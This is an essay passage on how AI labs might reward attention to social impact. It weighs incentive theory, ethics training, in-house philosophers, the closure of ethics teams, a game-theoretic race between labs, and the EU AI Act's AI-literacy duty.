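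Kerr advises an organisation to find out what it actually rewards, then change its rewards to match what it wants. He accepts that some people do good work without any reward, but says that an employer who benefits from this is "only a fortunate bystander". Supporters of training might reply that a lab can make such work more likely by teaching people to care. Kerr's article can't settle that, because it is mainly a collection of well-chosen cases. He admits that he added some data to the original to satisfy reviewers who disliked its tone.

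Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, dispute Kerr's word "folly". They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may be wise to reward one while hoping for the other. An AI lab wants both launches and caution. If it rewarded caution as strongly as launches, it might get excessive reviews of harmless products. But if it rewards only launches, it has to rely on something else for caution, such as conscience, professional norms or a manager's example. So this defence of existing rewards makes ethics training more important, provided that training works.

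### The multitask model

Rewarding one task can harm another. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who cannot observe effort directly and pays according to measured results. A bonus makes the employee work harder in a job with a single task, but in a job with several it also shifts attention towards whatever the employer measures. Their main example is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

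The same reasoning applies to a developer who divides effort between capability work, which the lab can measure, and social impact work, which it can't. In the model, the best bonus for an extra day of capability work is

(*c* − *s* × *i*) / (1 + *r* × *v* × *k*)

Here *c* is the value to the lab of an extra day of capability work, *i* is the value of an extra day of impact work, and *s* is how much impact work the developer gives up for each extra day of capability work. The denominator accounts for luck. In it, *r* is the developer's dislike of risk, *v* is the variance of the errors in measuring capability work, and *k* is how much the bonus must rise to get one more day of capability work from the developer.

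Suppose the lab measures capability work perfectly, so *v* is zero and the denominator is 1. If *c* is 10, *i* is 8 and *s* is 0.5, the best bonus is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. A lab that ignored impact work would pay 10. If *s* were 0.75, meaning each extra day of capability work displaced three-quarters of a day of impact work, the best bonus would fall to 4. These invented figures show why a lab that cares about social impact might reduce a bonus that works as intended.

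The result depends on the two tasks competing. Sometimes they help each other, as when an engineer who tests a model thoroughly to improve its accuracy also finds that it gives dangerous medical advice. Then *s* is negative, and a stronger bonus for capability work also benefits social impact. The tasks compete more when a deadline leaves time to add a feature or to study its effects, but not both.

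Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an extreme case in which the best bonus is zero. A homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner can easily tell whether the contractor finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without them. If the homeowner pays a bonus for punctuality, a contractor who finds every kind of work equally tiring will put all the hours into finishing on time. For a fixed fee, the contractor will still do some work, because people don't dislike all work, and has no reason not to divide it as the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore has no punctuality bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

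A lab could copy this by dropping launch bonuses and asking developers to spend some of their time on the effects of what they build. But the proof assumes that the contractor has no preference between the tasks once the bonus is gone. Many developers prefer making models more capable, because they enjoy it and other employers will hire them for it. A fixed salary wouldn't change either reason, so they may still give that work most of their attention.

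In this model, an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by making the competing task less rewarding. When performance is hard to measure, employers can restrict how employees spend their time instead of relying on bonuses. Protected time is one such restriction, and its advantage is that the lab doesn't have to measure what the time achieved.

Some evidence from the electronics industry fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure. The model predicts that such employees will earn weaker commissions. But selling components is very different from judging a chatbot's social effects, and a lab can't use the theory to work out how large *s* or *i* is.

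### Training and rewards as complements

Ethics training and rewards for social impact may each be too weak alone to change how developers spend their time, but strong enough together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a day of capability work is worth 1 to a developer, counting pay, promotion prospects and enjoyment, while a day of social impact work is worth only 0.3, all of it personal satisfaction. Ethics training raises that satisfaction to 0.6, and a new promotion rule adds a reward of 0.5. A day of social impact work is then worth 0.6 with training alone, 0.8 with the rule alone and 1.1 with both, so it exceeds the value of capability work only when the two are combined.

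| | Satisfaction | Reward | Total for a day on impact | Total for a day on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Training only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Reward only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1 |

Ethics training or rewards alone change how developers feel but not what they do. Together, they make work on social impact the better choice for developers. A lab that tried each separately would conclude that neither works, but it would be wrong to abandon both.

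Labs don't always need both ethics training and a reward for impact work. A reward of 0.8 would be enough without training, since 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. A lab could also leave impact work unrewarded and reduce what a trained developer gets from a day on capability from 1 to 0.5, less than the 0.6 from a day on impact.

The illustration also assumes that the reward doesn't change satisfaction. Baum points out that extrinsic measures generally assume developers don't already want to choose beneficial designs. Developers who already want to do so may find a bonus insulting, or start doing only what it requires. If the reward cut a trained developer's satisfaction from 0.6 to 0.3, the total would be 0.8, and the developer would return to capability work.

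Real effort would shift gradually, partly because developers differ. Suppose their satisfaction from a day of impact work before training is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. Training alone adds 0.3, which takes nobody past the threshold of 1. With the reward of 0.5 alone, the most committed sixth of developers would choose impact work. With both measures, two-thirds would. The combined effect is still larger than the sum of the separate effects, but developers no longer all switch at once.

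Each developer would also change gradually. A developer who spends one day a month on social impact may catch some obvious problems and barely delay the main project, but by the tenth day they will find less and delay it more. Developers have heard companies announce new values before, so many will wait to see a colleague promoted under the new criteria before they risk much of their own time.

### Proxy measures and judgement

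Opponents object that labs can reward only proxies for social impact, such as ethics reviews completed, training hours or concerns raised. Developers will then produce more of whatever the lab counts. A reward for each concern raised would soon bring in many trivial ones, making serious ones harder to find.

Labs' existing habits make this more likely. Practitioners told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to express their work in terms of clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left, and some considered misleading measures a bigger threat than having none. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes employees who promote ethics inside technology companies and face pressure to prove their progress with numbers. Because their companies rewarded work based on measures, several spent time defining measures of fairness or ethics, which might not be measurable, when they could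 have been improving products.

Some parts of the work are easier to count. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, some practitioners' performance indicators now include how well they document model evaluations, which gives them a reason to keep up a laborious task. But documentation is useful only if someone reads and acts on it, and practitioners in the same body of research worry that it is becoming a compliance exercise.

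Rewards for stopping launches need particular care. Kerr describes a Florida county that paid psychiatrists $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated but only $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 such cases completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Perhaps most of the people examined really were incapacitated, but the fees meant nobody could trust the result. A lab that paid a bonus for every blocked launch would create the same doubt about its reviewers. Paying more for catching a larger fault causes a different problem. Kerr says American whistleblowers who can collect up to 30% of the amount of a fraud have a reason to let it grow before reporting it. A developer might likewise keep quiet about a small flaw until it became serious.

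The usual reply is that a lab can reward good judgement without counting anything. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises accounting research that followed Kerr for reducing reward systems to pay plans, as if measuring and paying for a behaviour were enough to obtain it. Managers already judge the design of complex software without a reliable score. A promotion committee could ask candidates to describe a decision that affected users or the public, the evidence they gathered, the people they consulted and what changed as a result. Colleagues from another team could check the account. Such a committee could have credited OpenAI's testers for reporting that something felt wrong, even though the launch went ahead. It could also credit reasonable warnings that proved mistaken, so that people would not wait for certainty before speaking up.

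Judgement can also fail. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch is a poor judge of the person who delayed it. Fluent writers may get credit for ordinary decisions they describe well. Managers may also mistake agreement with their own politics for ethical insight, which would matter a great deal when teams decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion. Committees can reduce that risk by judging how carefully someone examined a question and consulted others, rather than which answer they reached.

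The difference in reward must also be large enough to notice. At Kerr's insurance company, managers could rate no more than two people in each section as outstanding, and those two received a 5% rise. Nearly everyone else received 4%, and even grossly negligent employees received 3%. But an employee who was absent or late three times in six months lost the entire rise, so staff paid more attention to attendance than to quality. If a lab adds a paragraph on social impact to its review form but bases promotions on launches, developers will probably write the paragraph well without changing how they work.

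Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies another remedy, which is for an employer to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger bonuses for the first. At a lab, some staff would earn bonuses for making models more capable, while others would receive a fixed salary to study social impact. The two kinds of work would then no longer compete for one person's attention. This is harder to arrange when a single decision involves both, as when an engineer chooses how much weight to give users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

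## The case for employing specialists

If a lab split jobs as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests, some of its staff could study social impact full-time. Supporters of employing specialists want those staff to already know moral and political philosophy. A doctorate in philosophy usually takes at least four years, while the Oxford seminar for future philosopher-builders lasts eight weeks. An engineer who has taken the seminar may notice that a design is unfair to someone, but a philosopher is more likely to know the standard answers to the problem and their flaws. Engineers' time is also expensive, and a lab gives up engineering work for every hour they spend on such training.

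Labs already rely on specialists for law. They employ lawyers instead of teaching contract law to every engineer, and engineers know they can't sign a contract without consulting a lawyer. The lawyers would be of little use if nobody had to consult them, so the argument for employing ethics specialists is also an argument for giving them a place in decisions.

But many moral questions look like technical ones, so engineers can miss them more easily than they would a contract. When OpenAI added users' thumbs ratings to GPT-4o's reward signals, nobody had an obvious reason to consult a philosopher. Either specialists must work closely enough with engineers to spot such choices themselves, or engineers need enough training to know when to ask. Specialists also have no more public mandate than engineers, so the legitimacy objection applies to them too.

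### Philosophers in the labs

In April 2026, Google DeepMind advertised a job titled "Philosopher", according to a summary of a New York Times feature in Humanists Australia's *Philosophy Matters*. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of cognitive science who has kept a post at Cambridge, now has that title at the company. Shevlin (2026) lists his subjects there as machine minds, relationships between humans and AI, and human flourishing in a world with artificial general intelligence.

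*Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), a list kept by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, names Iason Gabriel and four others at Google DeepMind, and Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic. In July the site added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic "to work on alignment and character" and planned to keep teaching at New York University. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in June that the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

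AI labs employ few philosophers, although some press coverage suggests a hiring boom. Daily Nous names five philosophers at Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees. Even if the list misses nine out of ten, philosophers make up less than 1% of the staff. The University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026) summarises a report in The Economist that labs sometimes make job offers to philosophers before they graduate, and that philosophy graduates are less likely to be unemployed than computer science graduates. Moneywise's *Don't learn to code! AI will take your job* gives the 2024 rates as 5.1% and 7%. But labs employ too few philosophers to affect a national unemployment rate, and the rate for philosophy graduates had risen from 3.2% the year before.

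The role of some of these specialists is also unclear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that "hundreds of moral philosophers" contributed to ChatGPT's rules. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers*, a round-up of press coverage, says that OpenAI employed them, while Moneywise says that it consulted them. An outside consultant usually answers only the questions a company asks, and may never learn how the company used the answers.

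### A model's character and a company's choices

Much of the philosophers' work concerns how a model should behave. Askell and Carlsmith helped write Claude's constitution, an 84-page document published in January 2026 that describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model. The Week, drawing on The Economist, notes that developers must decide whether a model should follow strict rules, such as never lying, or weigh harms against benefits. The two approaches lead to different answers when a grieving user asks whether a parent died in pain and the truthful answer is yes. Philosophers have argued about such cases for centuries, so their training is useful here.

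Some philosophers do this sort of work from outside the companies. In a comment at Daily Nous, Samuel Elgin describes giving a model a moral dilemma, pressing it on the weak points in its argument and writing an assessment for the company. He says the programming is completely beyond him and that his role is solely to evaluate arguments.

Specialists who work on a model's character make some decisions that engineers would otherwise make, such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion. But a constitution for Claude doesn't determine whether a product manager should build a companion app, whose books a data team should use, or whether an executive should delay a launch. Employing specialists can replace ethics training for the people who make those choices only if the specialists work on those choices too.

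Oisín Keohane, a philosopher at Dundee, told The Irish Times that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it". The University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026) reports that he then mentioned Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. That refusal was a choice about customers and contracts, and a lab could train a scrupulously honest model and still sell it to anyone who paid.

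Shevlin's subjects could belong to either kind of work. Research on people's relationships with AI might lead to a gentler chatbot, or it might persuade executives to drop a product that profits from loneliness. His job title doesn't show which of these he can influence.

### Ethics-washing, pace and pay

The most common criticism of these appointments is that they are ethics-washing, which means using ethical language or staff to look responsible without changing decisions. *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) compares it to getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. Edward Harcourt, interim director of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, also told Wired (quoted in Moneywise) that companies benefit when the public believes they are doing something "incredibly unusual and incredibly powerful". On this view, hiring a philosopher makes the product look powerful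 as well as making the company look ethical.

Critics disagree about whether ethics-washing requires bad intentions. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade found that some definitions depend on a company's motives, such as attracting good publicity or heading off regulation, while others depend on its conduct. They define it by conduct, because outsiders can't observe motives. A company is ethics-washing if it signals a commitment to ethics and its actions don't sufficiently match. By this definition, a lab can be ethics-washing even if its leaders are sincere. The definition doesn't cover a lab that behaves badly but never mentions ethics.

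A philosopher can therefore be sincere and still contribute to ethics-washing. Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues add in *When There’s no Fun in Funding* that ethicists who take part in it may not be in a position to realise it. For example, an ethicist may spend a year writing careful advice and never learn that executives ignored it.

Other philosophers think the accusation has gone too far. Bietti argues in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that condemning companies' shallow use of ethics has led people to trivialise moral philosophy itself. Harcourt worries about what he calls "us-washing", where people who blame AI for treating human beings as instruments can avoid noticing that they already did so, as when a shop instructs its cashiers to smile. He thinks consumers share responsibility for what companies build, and rejects the idea that ethics must always oppose AI. These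 are good reasons not to dismiss every philosopher who joins a lab, though they aren't evidence that any particular appointment has changed a decision.

Pace is another problem. Moneywise quotes Daniel Fogal, a bioethicist at New York University, as saying that the best philosophy is usually slow and seldom a direct answer to what the market wants, and The Atlantic reported fears of a rush of low-quality work. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this predicament "philosophy with a deadline", a phrase Semafor recalled in its note on the hiring. The usual reply is that companies will act with or without advice. How good a reply that is depends on the question. Someone who has studied honesty for ten years can say something useful about flattery in an afternoon, but nobody is likely to establish whether a model has interests of its own before the next release.

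Philosophers in labs also depend on their employers. According to The Week, Wired raised the concern that even those with free rein are ultimately accountable to investors and shareholders. In *Thinkers Into Hinkers?* (The Philosopher, 2026), H. Mustafa Akyol fears the subtler effect of institutional pressure turning thinkers into people who apply a framework and no longer ask whether it is legitimate. A philosopher might then spend years improving a chatbot's manners without asking whether the company should sell it to children. Keeping a university post, as Shevlin and Lederman have done, gives a philosopher another job to fall back on after an argument with management, but no extra power to change management's decision.

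### What in-house ethics staff report

Companies employed people to handle ethics well before the hiring of 2026, and two interview studies describe their experiences. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 "ethics owners", people at large technology companies who were officially responsible for ethics or had made it a personal mission. Most had backgrounds in computer science and only one came from the humanities, so the study is better evidence about the job than about how philosophers would do it.

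Nearly all the ethics specialists interviewed said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Companies struggled to decide where to place them, since ethics overlapped with law, policy, product design and research. Three beliefs common in the industry also limited what the specialists could do. One is that technology companies are meritocracies, so talented engineers can handle ethics as well as anything else. Another is that social problems have technical solutions, which leads staff to look for a toolkit or a checklist. The third is that companies can do only what the market allows, so ethics must not cost much. One interviewee said that "ethics ... never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money".

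Metcalf and colleagues fear that a completed checklist will persuade a company that it has dealt with ethics. They compare this to the Challenger disaster. Diane Vaughan's study of the disaster found that NASA staff followed their risk procedures conscientiously and gradually came to treat warning signs as normal. One engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". They also found that companies learn from one another's scandals but seldom hear about the products that others decided not to launch.

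Their criticism also applies to training, because courses and codes of ethics make the individual engineer responsible for good decisions, so a company can blame the engineer when something goes wrong. The same can happen to a specialist.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali and three colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers in technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly, but ethics staff without authority to require changes had to rely on charm, contacts and good timing. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Another looked for the most influential personality on each team before presenting results. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they had built, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

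Many colleagues didn't know the specialists existed. The researchers also contacted ten product managers at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. A director told the researchers he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, since small teams couldn't keep auditing every product. He also said ethical problems rarely surfaced there because the company was "well-managed", although academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

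Staff who objected to a product took a personal risk. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his previous employer left because he expected that, if something went wrong near a launch, he would have to become a whistleblower with no protection. He said people in such jobs are often too junior to decide whether to stop a product but still have to deliver the bad news. Interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised groups bore more of this pressure, partly because their experience of discrimination made them more likely to speak up.

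The researchers approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who took part may be unusually frustrated, or the most worried people may have stayed away, so the study can't show how common these experiences are. It does show that persuasion sometimes works, since several interviewees had good results when a team consulted them while it was still forming the idea for a product.

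### What happened to dedicated teams

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. At its peak in 2020, it had about 30 employees, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and eliminated it in March 2023, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. In a recording from October 2022, a vice president, John Montgomery, told the team that the pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers was "very very high".

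The team had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written prompts, could imitate living artists almost perfectly if a user typed an artist's name and a medium. The team proposed blocking living artists' names. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking them, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. In Platformer's account, most of the memo's argument is about damage to Microsoft's brand, which suggests that the team had learned to express its concerns in terms executives cared about.

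Microsoft closed the team that questioned particular products but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's general rules. A former member of the closed team said that people read those rules and didn't know how to apply them.

Google's best-known failure was its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later after criticism of the council's membership. Biddle and colleagues doubt that the council would have achieved much anyway. Its unpaid members were to meet four times a year and make recommendations that Google's developers could ignore. Platformer reports that in 2020 Google fired Timnit Gebru, a researcher on its ethical AI team, after she published a paper critical of large language models, and that several other leaders in the department then left. The philosophers now at Google DeepMind work for a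 company with this history, but their employment also shows that such work can continue after a scandal.

OpenAI has reorganised repeatedly, dissolving its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, and later its AGI readiness team. In early 2026 it disbanded a seven-person mission alignment team, created in 2024 to promote the company's aim of benefiting all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. He and the company's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, had both left by August, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

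The same article covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Safety teams have a narrower subject than social impact, but the question of how to organise them is similar.

Closing a central team can have advantages. Montgomery told Microsoft's staff that their work was moving into product teams, and TNW notes that a central unit can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on. Specialists who sit beside engineers hear about choices sooner. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold, so someone there could still intervene. But a specialist inside a product team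 may answer to the manager whose launch the specialist wants to delay. Outsiders also find it harder to know whom to hold responsible.

### Advisers and decision-makers

Biddle and colleagues propose a test for whether an ethics office has power. The office must help the company cope with uncertainty, be hard to replace, and be so central that closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main business. Microsoft's ethics and society team failed the last condition, since Microsoft closed it and went on releasing AI products.

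They call any office without power merely performative, which is too harsh. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed sometimes improved products by persuasion alone. But persuasion works only while someone is willing to listen, and four powers make a specialist less dependent on goodwill:

- Access to projects, data and test results, without waiting for an invitation.
- Timing early enough to change the idea for a product as well as its warning label.
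- A veto, or at least a rule that a launch needs the specialist's approval.
- A protected budget that the head of a product team can't cut or redirect.

Few of the specialists described so far had more than two of them:

| | Access | Timing | Veto | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | From outside the company | Four meetings a year | None | Unpaid members |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team | Worked with product designers | Before launch | None reported | Cut until the team closed |
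| OpenAI's testers of GPT-4o | Used the model directly | Shortly before launch | None | Not disclosed |
| Formal review at a few companies in Ali's study | Mandatory impact assessment | Start of development | Committee approval for sensitive uses | Not reported |

A veto most clearly distinguishes a decision-maker from an adviser, but it can have no effect in practice. Biddle and colleagues suggest asking whether an office has ever used its right to refuse a project. They also describe offices that have real power but still fail because they are too small, the company skips review when a deadline is close, or executives use the office to cover up misconduct.

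The size of the specialist team will matter more as AI speeds up development. Suppose five specialists each work 220 days a year and together review 200 launches, which gives them five and a half working days for each launch. If coding agents allow the company to triple its launches, the same team has less than two days for each, and its veto becomes a formality. Specialists also need money for smaller expenses. Some staff in Ali's study had to persuade product teams to use project budgets to pay for relabelling a faulty dataset.

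Few executives will readily give anyone the power to delay their products. Biddle and colleagues think an ethics office can become powerful when customers demand it, governments require it, or hard-to-replace investors or employees threaten to leave. They admit that all three pressures are hard to sustain. Customers rarely know what happens inside a lab, and executives who support an ethics office may change their minds when a rival releases a better model. A legal requirement can outlast such changes of mind, because a company that needs its ethics office's approval to sell a product legally can't close the office without replacing it.

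## The case for relying on outside rules instead of lab culture

Executives can overrule a lab's ethics staff more easily than they can ignore a law. Some critics would therefore rely mainly on outside rules, such as statutes, inspections by regulators and lawsuits from people harmed by a product. They argue that companies set ethics aside when it conflicts with profit or speed, and that attention to internal ethics can delay laws that would still bind them.

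### Why ethics gives way

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, reviewed the technology industry's ethics efforts in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021). He found that companies' ethics codes were too abstract to settle particular decisions and that nobody could enforce them. Ethics boards couldn't veto projects, and professional societies for computing had no serious way to punish members who broke their codes. Software engineers don't need a licence to practise, so they can't lose one as doctors can.

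Green objects that ethics training appeals to the good intentions of engineers, who seldom control what their company does. Executives can hide a project's purpose from them, and engineers who find out and protest often end up leaving while the project continues. He traces many harms to business models that depend on collecting huge amounts of personal data. An engineer who has studied the ethics of privacy can make a product somewhat less intrusive, but can't change how the company earns money.

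Even when employee protests stop a project, they may not change the company's policy for long. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after employees objected on ethical grounds. It then wrote a set of AI principles, but several years later it was aggressively pursuing new Pentagon contracts.

In *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), Luke Munn, a researcher at Western Sydney University, argues that legislation takes time to draft, pass and enforce, and that published principles let companies carry on in the meantime without fines or lawsuits. He also thinks that developing principles uses money and expertise that could go into more effective work, such as auditing AI systems.

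Green cites the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had 52 members, only four of them ethicists. One of the four, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had the job of drafting "red lines" that AI applications should never cross, but industry representatives who wanted a more positive document removed them. Metzinger later accused the industry of using ethics debates as decoration.

This is one disappointed participant's account, and delay is hard to prove because nobody knows when a law would otherwise have passed. The group's guidelines may have postponed or softened the European Union's AI Act, but they didn't prevent it. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and bans some uses of AI.

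Both critics are less hostile to philosophy than Munn's title suggests. Green calls moral philosophy essential to improving technology, and wants companies and universities to combine training with activism and policy reform. Munn mainly criticizes lists of principles, and he complains, much as Harland did, that technical degrees neglect ethics.

Pope Leo takes a similar view in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). In paragraph 106 he writes, "It is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract", and calls for robust laws, independent oversight, informed users and a political system that accepts its responsibilities. Otherwise, he warns, the people who control data, infrastructure and computing power will shape the rules. Five paragraphs later he appeals to developers' consciences, so he evidently doesn't think law makes conscience unnecessary.

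### A race between two labs

The encyclical also criticises the race for ever more powerful algorithms. A simple example shows why two labs might race even if both would prefer not to. Each lab decides whether to develop its next model carefully or fast, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and stand for how well each lab does:

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
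| Lab A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. A does better by 1 in either case if it is fast, and the same is true for B. Both labs therefore choose speed and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

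Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any lab that is fast. A fast lab with a careful rival gets 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by being careful. A fast lab with a fast rival gets 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 it would get by being careful. Being careful is now better whatever the other lab does, so both labs are careful and get 3, and neither is penalized.

Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect, provided the regulator always catches a fast lab. If it catches only 40% of them, a penalty of 2 averages out to 0.8 per fast lab, which is below 1, so labs again do better by being fast. The regulator would have to raise the penalty above 2.5 or get better at detecting violations.

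Ethics training could replace the penalty if it made the leaders of both labs dislike recklessness enough. But if only A's leaders change, A is careful and gets nothing, while B is fast and gets 4. B can spend its winnings on a bigger model, so the more ethical lab may end up with less influence over the industry. A law avoids this problem by applying to both labs, unless B is in another country. In that case, A is careful and still gets nothing, which is why opponents of national AI laws often point to foreign competitors.

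Real labs also face this choice repeatedly. A lab that abandons caution gains 1 immediately, but if its rival responds by being fast from then on, the lab gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Labs that care about the future might therefore stay careful without any law. But this works only if each lab can see what the other is doing, and labs keep much of their work secret. The table also includes only the labs. People harmed by a faulty model would have a reason to want regulation even if speed were best for both labs.

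### Ethics suppression at four companies

Victor Frimpong, of SBS Swiss Business School, looked for the effects of competition at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) defines ethics suppression as a situation in which a company has formal ethical oversight that makes little practical difference to decisions. Unlike ethics-washing, the term concerns the authority of the people doing the oversight. Frimpong describes five mechanisms:

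- Ethics staff can raise concerns but have no power to delay or change a launch.
- Shorter development cycles leave less time for review, so it becomes a formality.
- Executives put speed and technological leadership ahead of ethical concerns.
- Engineering, legal, policy and product teams share responsibility, and nobody is clearly accountable.
- The company publicises its ethics work but gives it little influence over decisions.

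In Google's case, Frimpong emphasises divided responsibility and the dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team. The evidence on OpenAI includes the departures of safety researchers and the 2023 leadership crisis. Meta released its Llama models openly and quickly, and according to Frimpong, its oversight tended to address problems after deployment rather than during development.

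Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treats the company as evidence that mature governance is vulnerable. That inference is weak, because a company can be under pressure without giving in to it. In a 2022 recording, a Microsoft vice president told the ethics and society team about the pressure to ship OpenAI's models. This is better evidence, though it concerns only one team.

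The study relies on public documents such as company policies, executives' statements and news reports. Frimpong interviewed nobody and saw no internal records, and acknowledges that another researcher might have interpreted the same material differently. A bigger problem is that Frimpong selected firms that faced strong competition and already had documented governance controversies. Without a company under weaker pressure for comparison, the study can't show that competition caused the trouble. It would also miss a case in which an ethics team quietly stopped a bad product, because such successes rarely make the news.

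The study is more useful as a list of things a regulator could check. Frimpong suggests looking at who can veto a deployment, whom safety reviewers report to, and whether their objections affect decisions when time is short. Frimpong also suggests minimum testing periods and compulsory pauses for review. If the law required every lab to test a model for six weeks, a lab would no longer fall six weeks behind its rivals by being careful. Legislators wouldn't have to decide what the tests should find, but a lab could still waste the six weeks on poor tests.

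### The EU's duty to train staff

Law can also require companies to teach their staff. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work. It originally required both to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025). The article also covers contractors and others who operate the systems for these companies, and it applies to American labs that sell their systems in Europe.

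AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Before the law changed in 2026, the European Commission explained companies' AI literacy duty in *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers. At a minimum, a company had to give its staff a general understanding of AI, consider whether it was a provider or a deployer, assess the risks of its systems, and plan its training accordingly. Just asking staff to read a system's instructions often wouldn't be enough. But companies didn't have to test employees or obtain a certificate, and the Commission only "encouraged" companies to cover principles of ethics and governance.

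Companies could meet the literacy duty most easily for the people who build AI. The Commission said that a company could normally treat someone with a degree or experience in AI development as literate without further steps. It added that the company should still consider what else such people might need to know, including the ethical aspects of AI. An engineer who sets the weights of a chatbot's reward signals could therefore count as literate under Article 4 without having studied moral or political philosophy.

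In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU rules. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council, which represents member states' governments, wanted literacy measures to be voluntary, while the Parliament wanted a stricter text. The law firm calls their compromise a binding "obligation of means", which requires companies to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result.

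The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new Article 4, companies need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy, and the Commission and the member states must help them comply, partly by publishing practical examples. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before national authorities were due to start enforcing the original duty.

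The regulation's preamble says that strict obligations would not suit every kind of company and would burden smaller ones in particular. This concern is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but it hardly applies to a lab with thousands of staff and billions of dollars. The preamble also says that AI literacy should be a strategic priority for companies "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". This leaves part of the problem to company culture, which sceptics such as Green and Munn distrust.

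### Why law needs informed insiders

Defenders of training and specialists reply that laws come late. The EU's AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024 with a list of prohibited practices that didn't specifically cover "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators added them to the list in July 2026, after the apps had spread widely. Until then, a developer who refused to build such a tool had to rely on conscience or on other laws.

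The new ban also leaves a lot to the judgement of people inside companies. It covers systems designed to make such images and any system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A provider must account for likely misuse and keep its safeguards in line with the best available methods. A company's engineers have to imagine how users might abuse an image generator before regulators have seen it. Training in recognising harm could help them, as could a specialist with access to the project.

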